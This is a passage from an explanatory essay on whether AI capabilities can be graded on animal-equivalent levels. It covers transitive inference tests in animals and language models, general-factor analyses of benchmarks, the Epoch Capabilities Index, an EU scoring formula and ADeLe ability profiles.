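Experimenters can test these explanations by giving extra rewards for D or another low-ranking item. If reward history decides the choice, the animal should then start getting the order wrong. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* describes an earlier experiment in which animals still chose B over D after extra training on D and E, even though their reward history should then have favored D.

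Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, used a list of seven items, A to G. Before teaching the list, they showed only F and G for a whole block of trials, so F built up a long record of reward. This should have made it hard to learn that every item except G beats F. The monkeys learned the list anyway, and over many sessions they came to expect that new items would beat F. People new to the task were biased towards F, but only briefly. A tester who used only their first few trials might wrongly conclude that people are worse at reasoning than monkeys.

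These results count against the simplest reward-based explanations, at least for monkeys. More complicated reward-based models still fit much of the data, and other species may use other methods. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* reports that bees that had learned a five-item list of odours showed no preference for B over D. Drake University's *relational learning* page reports that some pigeons rely on reward values in these tests and others don't, and that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impairs only the second group. If "pigeon-level" meant passing this test, two pigeons could reach it by different methods.

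### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

In *Position*, Rane and colleagues gave similar problems to the language model GPT-4o. Most prompts listed relations between neighbouring items, followed by questions about pairs of items. The longer lists had seven items. Some ranked animals by their true size, some reversed that order, and others used strings of eight random characters. They also switched between the words "bigger than" and the symbol ">", which shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the relation.

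The last task was closer to an animal experiment. The model saw two neutral words at a time, chose one, and learned whether it was correct. The six neighbouring pairs appeared ten times each, and the model learned them within three to five trials. Rane and colleagues then tested it on new pairs from the middle of the list, such as B and F. These are the results in the draft of the paper:

| Task | Correct answers |
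|---|---|
| Simple question, A against C | 100% |
| Simple question, B against D | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reversed order | 78% |
| Seven words learned by trial and error | 40% |

The model was roughly at chance on the last task, where guessing would give 50%. On the longer lists, its mistakes followed a pattern also seen in animals. It was more accurate on neighbouring pairs near the beginning and at the very end of the list than on neighbouring pairs in the middle. It was also more accurate on pairs whose items were further apart in the list, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect.

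Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o lacked a general ability for transitive inference. The 40% is weak support, because nothing in the trial-and-error task indicates that the words are in an order. The right answers could follow the pattern of rock-paper-scissors, where scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, but scissors don't beat rock. A subject that has learned six separate right answers has done everything the feedback required. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own tests in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, and treat them as revealing what a model tends to assume rather than what it can do. Many animals do assume an order, so the difference from GPT-4o is interesting. But GPT-4o got 92% with random strings once the prompt stated the relation, which suggests its performance on the last task understated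 its competence.

The drop to 78% with reversed animals is better evidence of a weakness, since the prompt contained everything the model needed. Buckner's warning applies here because people have the same weakness. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, showed people eight statements about the weights of nine animals and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. People were less accurate when the statements put the animals in a shuffled order than when the order matched reality, especially when the right answer contradicted what they knew. Rane and colleagues' figures also come from a single model, which is now far behind the leading ones.

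### Two ways to get the right answer

Russin and colleagues worked out how to tell two methods apart by their errors. One method is to place items on a mental line and compare their positions. Distant items are harder to confuse, so accuracy rises with distance. The other is to go through the clues one at a time, so a longer chain has more chances for error. If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of five succeeds only 77% of the time.

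Russin and colleagues had forty people practise judging pairs from a fixed order of seven pictures, usually with clues on the screen and with feedback after each answer. When tested on these pictures without useful clues, people did better on pairs that were further apart in the order. When the pictures were new and the clues were on the screen, they were less accurate and slower on distant pairs. Language models behaved in much the same way. For 15 of the 18 models compared, accuracy rose with distance for familiar facts, such as which country has more people, and fell with distance for made-up facts about people's heights.

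This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4o, which did better on distant pairs even with random strings. The end items may explain the difference. The first item in a list only appears as the bigger one, so a model can get its pairs right without a chain of reasoning. In a seven-item list, two of the five pairs with items two places apart include an end item, but both pairs with items five places apart include one. Rane and colleagues tested every pair, while Russin and colleagues left out the end items.

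Russin and colleagues also checked which methods the model used by interfering with it, as brain researchers do with lesions. In Qwen3-32B, they erased the pattern of activity that represented where familiar items ranked. The model got worse at answering from memory but could still reason from clues. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, the parts that pick out relevant earlier text, had roughly the opposite effect. These results are much stronger evidence of two separate methods than the scores alone.

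Russin and colleagues know of no non-human animal whose accuracy falls with distance in this way. A model that reasons from clues may therefore match a rat's score on B and D while using a method that researchers have so far found only in people and other AI systems. The grade "rat-equivalent" would then be a poor predictor of how the model will do on a longer list.

### Functional abilities and what a regulator needs

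Animal researchers can report a pass without claiming to know how the animal did it, by putting "functional" before the name of the ability. For example, adult meerkats bring young pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers call this "functional teaching" because most definitions of teaching require the teacher to have some idea of what the pupil knows, and nobody has shown that meerkats do. Rane and colleagues recommend the same practice for language models, so a model that passes tests about other people's beliefs would have "functional theory of mind". Freire and colleagues also accept "as-if" descriptions of AI systems, and treat any stronger claim as a separate question for each capacity.

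A description of what the system does is usually enough when a danger has already appeared in a test. If a system breaks into a well-defended computer, the owner suffers the same loss whether the system reasoned its way in or copied an attack from its training data. A regulator therefore doesn't need to wait for philosophers to agree on what counts as real planning.

A regulator tests a system to predict what it will do elsewhere, so it matters how the system got its score. Two systems can score the same on a test, but one that copied a known attack mainly threatens computers with the same flaw, while one that can find new flaws threatens many more.

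Geerts and colleagues trained two groups of small networks of the same general type as language models. One group learned a fixed order of seven images from neighbouring pairs and could then judge pairs it had never seen together. The other group was given a new order each time, with all the neighbouring pairs shown, and practised only on questions about those pairs. These networks did very well on the practice questions but failed on pairs that were further apart, unless one of the images was at the end of the order. The researchers found a mechanism inside these networks that looked up the matching pair and copied its answer. Both groups would have passed a test that used only neighbouring pairs.

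The lookup came from the networks' training, not from a limit of their design. When Geerts and colleagues began by training such networks to find straight-line relationships between numbers, the networks could handle the distant pairs and no longer showed the lookup mechanism. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons (2026)* reports that other small networks trained only on neighbouring pairs also came to represent the items along a line.

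A failure needs as careful an interpretation as a pass. Geerts and colleagues told seven full-sized language models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, where the greatest and smallest items would be next to each other. All but the smallest model did better with the line. The difference was largest when the order contradicted what the models had learned about the world. A model that fails an examiner's test may pass when a user adds a sentence to the prompt.

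So the regulator needs some evidence about the system's method, but doesn't need to decide whether the system "really" reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Alex Taylor and colleagues to look for a process's "signature", its whole pattern of successes, errors, limits and biases. For transitive inference, an examiner could vary the length of the list, the wording and the familiarity of the items, and report accuracy for each distance between items in the list. If the developer gives access to the model's internal workings, the examiner could also disable parts of it, as Russin and colleagues did.

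### How long an attribution can take to settle

Disputes about method can last a long time, even when the experiments are careful. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old babies a puppet show in which a shape with googly eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper then pushed it up, or a hinderer pushed it down. Most of the babies later reached for the helper. The researchers ran control experiments to rule out simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that babies judge others by how they treat third parties.

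In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf and colleagues proposed another explanation. The climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and babies might just like bouncing. When they moved the bounce to the hinderer's scene, the babies preferred the hinderer. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about equally often.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that unless the climber looked towards the top of the hill, babies might not realise it was trying to get there, and so might not see the other puppets as helping or hindering. Other laboratories then had trouble getting the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 babies reached for the helper (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020).

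By then researchers had organised a much larger test across 37 laboratories. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found no significant preference for the helper. They concluded that the effect in the hill show is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist.

This came seventeen years after the first study. The evidence from the hill show now looks poor, but the broader claim that babies prefer helpful characters is still open. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) cites an analysis of the combined research that finds an overall preference for helpful characters, even with the failed replications included. It also reports a new positive result from a different show, in which puppets either return a lost ball or take it away. Babies who watched online looked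 more at the helper, but they showed no reliable preference when each puppet acted out of character once.

Some of this delay would be shorter with AI, because software tests are quick to repeat. But nobody published the bouncing explanation for five years, even though the bounce was visible in the original paper's videos. Faster testing helps only after someone has thought of an alternative explanation to test, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. A regulator would therefore do better to base a duty on what a system did under stated conditions than on a claim about its mind.

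## Reducing many tests to one number

An examiner could have dozens of results for one system, each obtained under stated conditions, but the draft rule requires a single grade. In the invented table of scores, System X scored 80 in the maze and 5 at the barrier, and its average of 25 described neither result. An average is informative only if a system that is good at one task is usually good at the others. Psychologists have a method for checking this, which researchers have now used on mice, monkeys, birds and language models.

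### Finding the main component

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, g, explained the pattern. A single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests is called a general factor. A common way to look for one is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between subjects, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.

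Four invented systems and two tests are enough to show how it works.

| System | Maze | Barrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 |

Each system's average is 20 points above or below the overall mean of 60, and its two scores are each 10 points from its own average. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the mean of the squared distances, so it is 400 for the averages and 100 for the scores around those averages. The first principal component is the average, which accounts for 400 of the total variance of 500, or 80%. The second is the difference between the two scores, which accounts for the other 20%.

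If a regulator took the 80% as a reason to grade by the average, A and B would get the same grade, although A is 20 points better at the barrier. If the harm in question depends on getting round barriers, the relevant information is in the 20% that the average leaves out.

The first component's share also depends on the number of tests. Correlation (r) measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise together. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the first component of K tests has a share of (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. The table has two tests with an r of 0.6, so the share is 1.6 / 2, or 80%. Five uncorrelated tests would still give 20%, and small samples raise the figure by chance.

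### General factors within a species

In people, the general factor g typically explains about 40% of the variation in test scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for a similar factor in other animals. It uses g for a factor found by comparing individuals of one species, and G for one found by comparing species. In rodents, g usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation.

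The table shows four of the samples they list. The values in the last two columns are rough because they come from the formula above, which assumes that all correlations are equal, and real correlations never are.

| Animals | Measures | First component | Share if unrelated | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
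| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 17% | 0.38 |
| 53 rhesus macaques | 3 | 62% | 33% | 0.43 |

The general factor appears much stronger in the second macaque sample than in the first, mostly because it was calculated from three measures instead of six.

There is some evidence that the general factor (g) in mice is more than a statistical by-product. Mice with high g did better on separate tests of reasoning, and training their working memory raised their g. Nor did g simply reflect how fearful or stressed they were. But one experiment with 60 mice found no general factor, and the first component explained only 19% of the variance.

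Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. This result is mostly consistent with the rodent studies. With five tests, an average correlation of 0.185 gives a first component that explains about 35% of the variance, well within the range that Burkart and colleagues report.

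The correlation is the more useful figure for a regulator because its square is the share of the variation in one test that another test predicts. Here that share is about 3%, so an examiner who knew a rat's maze score could predict very little about its performance at the barrier.

The results for birds are mixed. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports weak correlations, some of them negative, among four abilities in pheasants. The first component explained 35% of the variance, compared with the 25% expected from four unrelated measures. Most other birds have given results more like those of mice, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, but song sparrows needed two factors. The choice of tasks also affects the result, because a factor can appear when several tasks depend on one process, such as associative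 learning, rather than on a general ability, as *General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out.

### Why a factor within a species does not rank species

Even if one general factor explained all the variation in test scores among rats, and another did so among apes, this would not show that apes rank above rats. Suppose three animals of one species score 70, 80 and 90 in the maze and 40, 50 and 60, respectively, at the barrier. Three animals of a second species score 40, 50 and 60 in the maze and 70, 80 and 90 at the barrier. Each species is 30 points better on one task, so neither ranks above the other overall. Within each species, the two scores correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation, but across all six animals the correlation is −0.54.

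Individuals within a species differ for different reasons than species do. A healthy, attentive mouse may do better than a sick one on every test. Rats and pigeons have evolved separately for a very long time and differ in their eyes and diets, and these differences can help a species on one task but hurt it on another.

The reverse inference is also unsafe. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee and colleagues (2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. They did this because earlier work had compared whole groups of primates, which they thought left it unclear whether the correlations came from shared mental mechanisms or from something unrelated to intelligence. The tamarins' scores showed a general factor. But when researchers gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children the same battery of tasks, the two groups' scores had different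 factor structures.

The best case for a ranking comes from data on the species themselves. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, used counts of reported behaviour, such as tool use, to measure five abilities in 69 primate species. The counts for four of the abilities came from earlier researchers' search of more than 4,000 articles. Species differed most on the abilities most closely tied to the common factor, as one would expect if primates differ mainly in general intelligence. The resulting order of primate groups also broadly agrees with rankings from laboratory tests.

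That is a point in favour of grades among primates. But the pattern rests on only five data points, one for each ability, and the data are counts of reports rather than test scores. A monkey that cracks nuts in front of tourists may be reported more often than an equally able one that lives high in the canopy. The data also don't cover rats or insects, so they can't support the lower two levels of the draft rule.

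Burkart and colleagues' review drew objections to the whole approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, replied that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, listed the ranking of species by cognitive ability among their concerns. A regulator could accept a statistical abstraction if it predicted something, but it would also have to cover the species named in the law.

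### General factors in AI models

AI benchmarks are much more closely correlated than animal tests, which suggests that a single number describes language models better than it describes mice. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found about 66% for 591 models on 12 benchmarks. These shares imply typical correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.75, compared with about 0.2 for animals.

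Other researchers have needed more than one component. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text). In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied PCA to 77 open models. Their first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

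The share depends heavily on which models the researcher includes. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used the same four benchmarks throughout. The first component explained 93% of the variation across all 22 models with complete scores, but only 64% across four models released from September 2024 on. Four models are too few to establish a change, as Krakauer acknowledges. Four sets of scores can't produce more than three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

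Still, one should expect a drop. In a group of children aged 4 to 16, shoe size is closely related to vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among ten-year-olds, the relation nearly vanishes. A set of models ranging from the weak ones of 2022 to the strong ones of 2025 is like the mixed-age group, but a regulator mostly has to separate models close to a threshold, and these are more like the ten-year-olds.

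Krakauer tested this by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and subtracting the trend. With five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains.

Model size explains some of the rest. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that the general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes model size in its analysis as a separate term from the capabilities that the benchmarks are meant to measure.

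Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and work to improve scores on the same benchmarks. Many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. If these similarities produce the correlation, a developer who trains a model differently could break it. Hardy and colleagues found signs of this when they looked at MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Several kinds of training that improved a model's ability to follow instructions were associated with lower MuSR scores after accounting for the general factor.

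Krakauer looked for similar trade-offs by removing the first component and examining what was left. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, which he took as a sign of specialisation hidden under the general factor. But the removal itself produces much of this effect. In the table of four systems, removing each system's average leaves +10 on one test and −10 on the other, a perfect negative correlation. With five tests of similar weight, the same operation produces an average correlation of about −0.25 from pure noise, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The individual pairs may be more informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions stayed positively related after the removal, as did school arithmetic and coding.

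### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt to put language models on one general scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, fitting all these values together to the known scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, both invented. A model with capability C should score 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2(C − 150))), which is 50% at 150, 88% at 160, 98% at 170 and 99.8% at 180. The step from 150 to 160 adds 38 percentage points, while the equal step from 170 to 180 adds less than two. By then the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to 100% that it can hardly distinguish them. The index can keep rising because harder benchmarks can still distinguish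 these models, and results from models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two sets.

Epoch AI set the index's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In theory, a gain of the same number of points is equally impressive anywhere on the index. That would make it an interval scale, on which differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150.

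In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the 198 models on the index, at 161. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a record 174 for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. The leading score rose by 13 points in about five months. An Epoch AI analysis from September had put the usual pace at about 14 points a year.

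The index would work better as a general warning than as a legal grade. A model's score can change when Epoch AI adds data about other models, even if the model itself has not changed. A highly specialised model may also score low despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cyberattacks. The cyber version includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks would have little reason to prefer the general index.

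### A formula for the EU

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) turned a principal component into a number a regulator could calculate in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published it in October 2025 as outside advice, not as the Commission's position. It is one of the studies on measuring "high impact capabilities" under the AI Act more directly than by training compute.

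They ran 33 models on four benchmarks, adjusted the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread, and took the first principal component. To calculate it from ordinary scores between 0 and 1, the regulator multiplies a model's score on each benchmark by a fixed weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, serves as the example reference model. The table gives the weights and works out its score.

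| Benchmark | Contents | GPT-4o's score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects, with ten options each | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a set of mathematics problems | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
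| Constant | | | | −5.25 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.98** |

The published figure is 0.99 because the weights in the formula are rounded. If the regulator used GPT-4o as its reference, any model that scored at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight only because the models' scores on it were closer together, so each point counts for more. After adjusting for spread, each benchmark contributes about a quarter.

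The first component explained 69% of the variation, the second 18% and the third 6%. A high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another, so the formula has the same weakness as the average of A and B. The benchmarks it combines may also be only weakly correlated. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, although in a small set of models.

A more serious problem is that no model can score above 4.90, the score for perfect marks on every test (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25). Losing ten percentage points on every test lowers the score by 10.15 × 0.1, or about 1.0. A model with 90% on every test therefore scores 3.89, one with 95% scores 4.39 and one with 99% scores 4.80.

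The best model in the table, o3-mini from January 2025, scored 3.11. All the progress since then has to fit into the remaining 1.8 points, which is less than the distance from GPT-4o to o3-mini. The formula would give 4.90 to any model with full marks, whether it could do little else or could also prove new theorems. Hobbhahn and colleagues would remove a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of its ceiling. This warning would come late, since a few errors in the answer key could keep every model below 99% indefinitely. Their proposal would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases.

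Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored −2.66, below a small Llama 2 model from 2023, because it kept running out of space before it submitted an answer. The table gives the same Llama 2 model 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, which is hard to believe of a model that got 8% on MMLU-Pro. This figure may be one of the estimates used to fill gaps in the data. Such errors can affect other models' scores, because the weights and the constant depend on every row.

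The order of the models was fairly stable when Hobbhahn and colleagues altered the data. Removing MMLU-Pro reversed about 23 of the 528 pairs of models, and removing both MMLU-Pro and HumanEval reversed about 53. But the models ranged from Llama 2 to o3-mini, so most pairs were easy to order. A small change could still move a model across the example cut-off. Mistral Large missed it by 0.05, and 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it over. Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast on their leaderboard. After they adjusted for noise, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% kept its place.

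### Where a rat would go on the scale

No animal can take any of the four tests. A rat given a lever for each answer option would press at random, scoring about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, and 25% on GPQA-diamond, which has four. It would score zero on the other two, which require written answers. Its combined score would be 0.26 + 0.82 − 5.25 = −4.17. A honeybee or a chimpanzee pressing levers at random would get the same result, so the formula would give all three levels of the draft rule the same combined score.

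The Epoch index compares models that never took the same benchmark by using others that took both. Language models could in principle connect rats to the index in the same way, because they have taken the benchmarks and some have also attempted rodent tasks. But Claude Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than the rodent reference figure in Bugaud's text mazes, so this method would place rats just below it on the index. That would imply that rats could answer most of the questions in a graduate science exam. The method works among language models because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Nobody has shown that maze scores and exam scores are related in that way across rats and machines.

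The missing condition is measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning in both groups. If a rat and a machine have equal ability, they should have the same expected score on each test. Psychologists check this in stages:

1. The same tests should group together in both populations. If maze and barrier scores reflect one ability in rats, they should do so in machines.
2. An extra unit of ability should raise the score by the same amount in both.
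3. Subjects with the same ability should get the same score, so neither group should have a head start.

Suppose the maze score is 20 + 10 × ability for rats and 50 + 10 × ability for machines, perhaps because the machines get a map. The first two conditions hold, but a score of 60 means an ability of 4 in a rat and 1 in a machine. Comparisons among rats or among machines would still be fair, but it would be wrong to call a machine "rat-level" because its score matched a rat's. When psychologists tested rats with objects instead of odours, the opposite happened, and the scores understated the rats' ability.

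The first condition already failed in the comparison of chimpanzees with children, two closely related primates who did the same tasks but showed different factor structures. With AI, it is hard even to define the second group. A rat belongs to a species, but a regulator could define the population of machines as all language models, all robots or this year's releases, and get a different factor from each. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that g describes a population, not an individual. Ability scores from the usual statistical models are also relative to the population used to estimate them, so scores from different populations aren't properly comparable, even on the same tests.

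An alternative is to plot each subject's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is high if the subject succeeds at nearly everything up to some difficulty and fails beyond it. On one set of letter puzzles, a person had higher generality than a computer program but lower capability. Neither figure depends on how other subjects did, as long as difficulty is defined by the task itself, for example by how many items the subject must remember. The ADeLe procedure also starts from what each task demands.

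This would let a regulator place a rat and a robot on the same scale for one ability, such as the number of maze arms each can keep track of. Combining several abilities into one level would still require evidence that they rise together in rats, in robots and across the two. The average correlation of 0.185 among animals' abilities casts doubt on whether they do so in rats.

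## Setting the cut-off and keeping it meaningful

Instead of a single number, a regulator can report an ability profile, which gives a separate level for each ability. Each ability needs its own scale and cut-off, and a level has to mean the same thing after examiners replace the test questions. The most developed method for this is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Examiners rate how demanding each question is, then find the level of demand at which a system succeeds half the time.

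### How ADeLe measures an ability

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how long a task takes and how unusual it is. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each scale, researchers write a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives example questions for each.
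2. A language model reads every test question and rates it on all 18 scales. A question about orbits might get level 3 for natural science, level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.
3. The system answers all the questions.
4. To measure one ability, the examiner sorts the questions by their level on that scale, leaving out any that have a higher level on another scale. Otherwise a system might fail an easy logic question because it didn't know a technical term.
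5. The examiner plots the success rate at each level and fits an S-shaped curve. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

A system with an ability of 4 therefore gets about half of the level 4 questions right, with a larger share of easier questions and a smaller share of harder ones.

In the first version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used LLaMA-3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024, as an example. It answered 62% of about 3,800 natural science questions correctly, which gave it an ability of 4.3. If someone padded the test with hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. System X's average, by contrast, changed whenever the regulator reweighted the tests.

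A profile can also explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek distilled a 14-billion-parameter model, training it on the output of a larger one. The distilled model scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another, although the creators of both said they tested mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions on the first benchmark required levels 0 to 2, while those on the second required about level 4 and sometimes 5.

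The method depends on the ratings, which came from GPT-4o. Five of the researchers rated a sample of questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Raters from outside the project would have been a stronger check.

The better evidence is that the ratings predict success on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to estimate, from the ratings alone, whether a model would get a question right. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program scored the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 75% on benchmarks the program had never seen.

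### What "1 person in 1,000" means

Most people do not know what an ability level of 4.3 means. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a human norm, which ties each level to the share of people who would succeed. A level 1 question would be one that 1 person in 10 gets right, a level 3 question one that 1 in 1,000 gets right, and a level 5 question one that 1 in 100,000 gets right. They wrote the study as outside advice for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

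The first version of the ADeLe paper used a different rule of thumb, in which level 3 corresponds to about 1 person in 100. A cut-off at level 4 could mean 1 person in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so legislators would have to write both the level and the fraction into the law.

The high levels are hard to check. If an examiner gives a level 3 question to 1,000 random people, on average one will get it right, but there is a 37% chance that nobody will. For a level 5 question, the examiner would need about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on questions of medium difficulty and extending the curve to harder ones, or recruiting experts for the hardest. But the accuracy of an extended curve depends on its assumed shape, and an expert's success doesn't show how rare it is to be able to answer the question.

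The norm also depends on which people it is based on. A question about chemical reactions may be level 1 among chemistry graduates and level 4 among all adults. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to base the norm on everyone in the world in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They started with results from existing tests, such as international school assessments, and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would do on the same questions.

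Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the language models one subgroup's results and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own results. On an international test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The language models apparently made the figures worse on that test, and estimating results for the whole world requires much more extrapolation.

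The estimates suggest that the same level means different things for different abilities. Each step up the scale made success among people about 17 times rarer for attention and about 5 times rarer for knowledge, but hardly any rarer for comprehension. Moving from level 2 to level 4 would therefore make success about 290 times rarer for attention and 26 times rarer for knowledge. These figures are rough, because they rely on the language models' estimates and on few hard questions, but they are a reason not to treat level 4 in one ability as equal to level 4 in another.

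### What an animal norm would take

Romero and colleagues compare their goal to horsepower, the unit James Watt used to put different machines on one scale. Horsepower worked as an animal-equivalent unit because power is a single physical quantity with a true zero, and once engineers had agreed on a figure for one horse, they could measure an engine without measuring any more horses.

A regulator could copy this approach for one ability at a time. Zhou and colleagues explain in their supplement that their list of abilities draws partly on research into animal cognition, but their rubrics cover only text tasks. The regulator would have to write new rubrics for physical demands, such as the number of maze arms an animal must remember. If rats succeed half the time with 12 arms (an invented figure), a robot that does the same has rat-level memory for places.

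The 50% rule doesn't work for animal tests that offer two choices, as many do. A rat that picks a door at random succeeds half the time however hard the task is, so under that rule it would seem to have unlimited ability. The examiner should use 75% for these tests, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The norm should also describe a typical rat. Defining a level as what 1 rat in 1,000 can do would require testing thousands of rats, and "rat-level" doesn't suggest an exceptional rat. Even measuring what a typical rat can do takes many animals. Estimating a pass rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 rats, so five levels of difficulty would take 500 rats per ability, and four abilities would take 2,000. Using the same 100 rats for every test would require fewer animals, but the rats would get practice from the earlier tests. With chimpanzees, the regulator would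 have to reuse the same animals, because even 100 is an unusually large sample.

### A cut-off of 4.0

Burden and colleagues show what happens when a regulator turns a profile back into a yes-or-no decision. They wanted to decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose" under the AI Act, which is a separate question from the systemic risk covered by Article 51. From a list of 14 abilities, they chose four domains:

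- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They left out navigation and physical movement, which are among the abilities an animal scale would most need.

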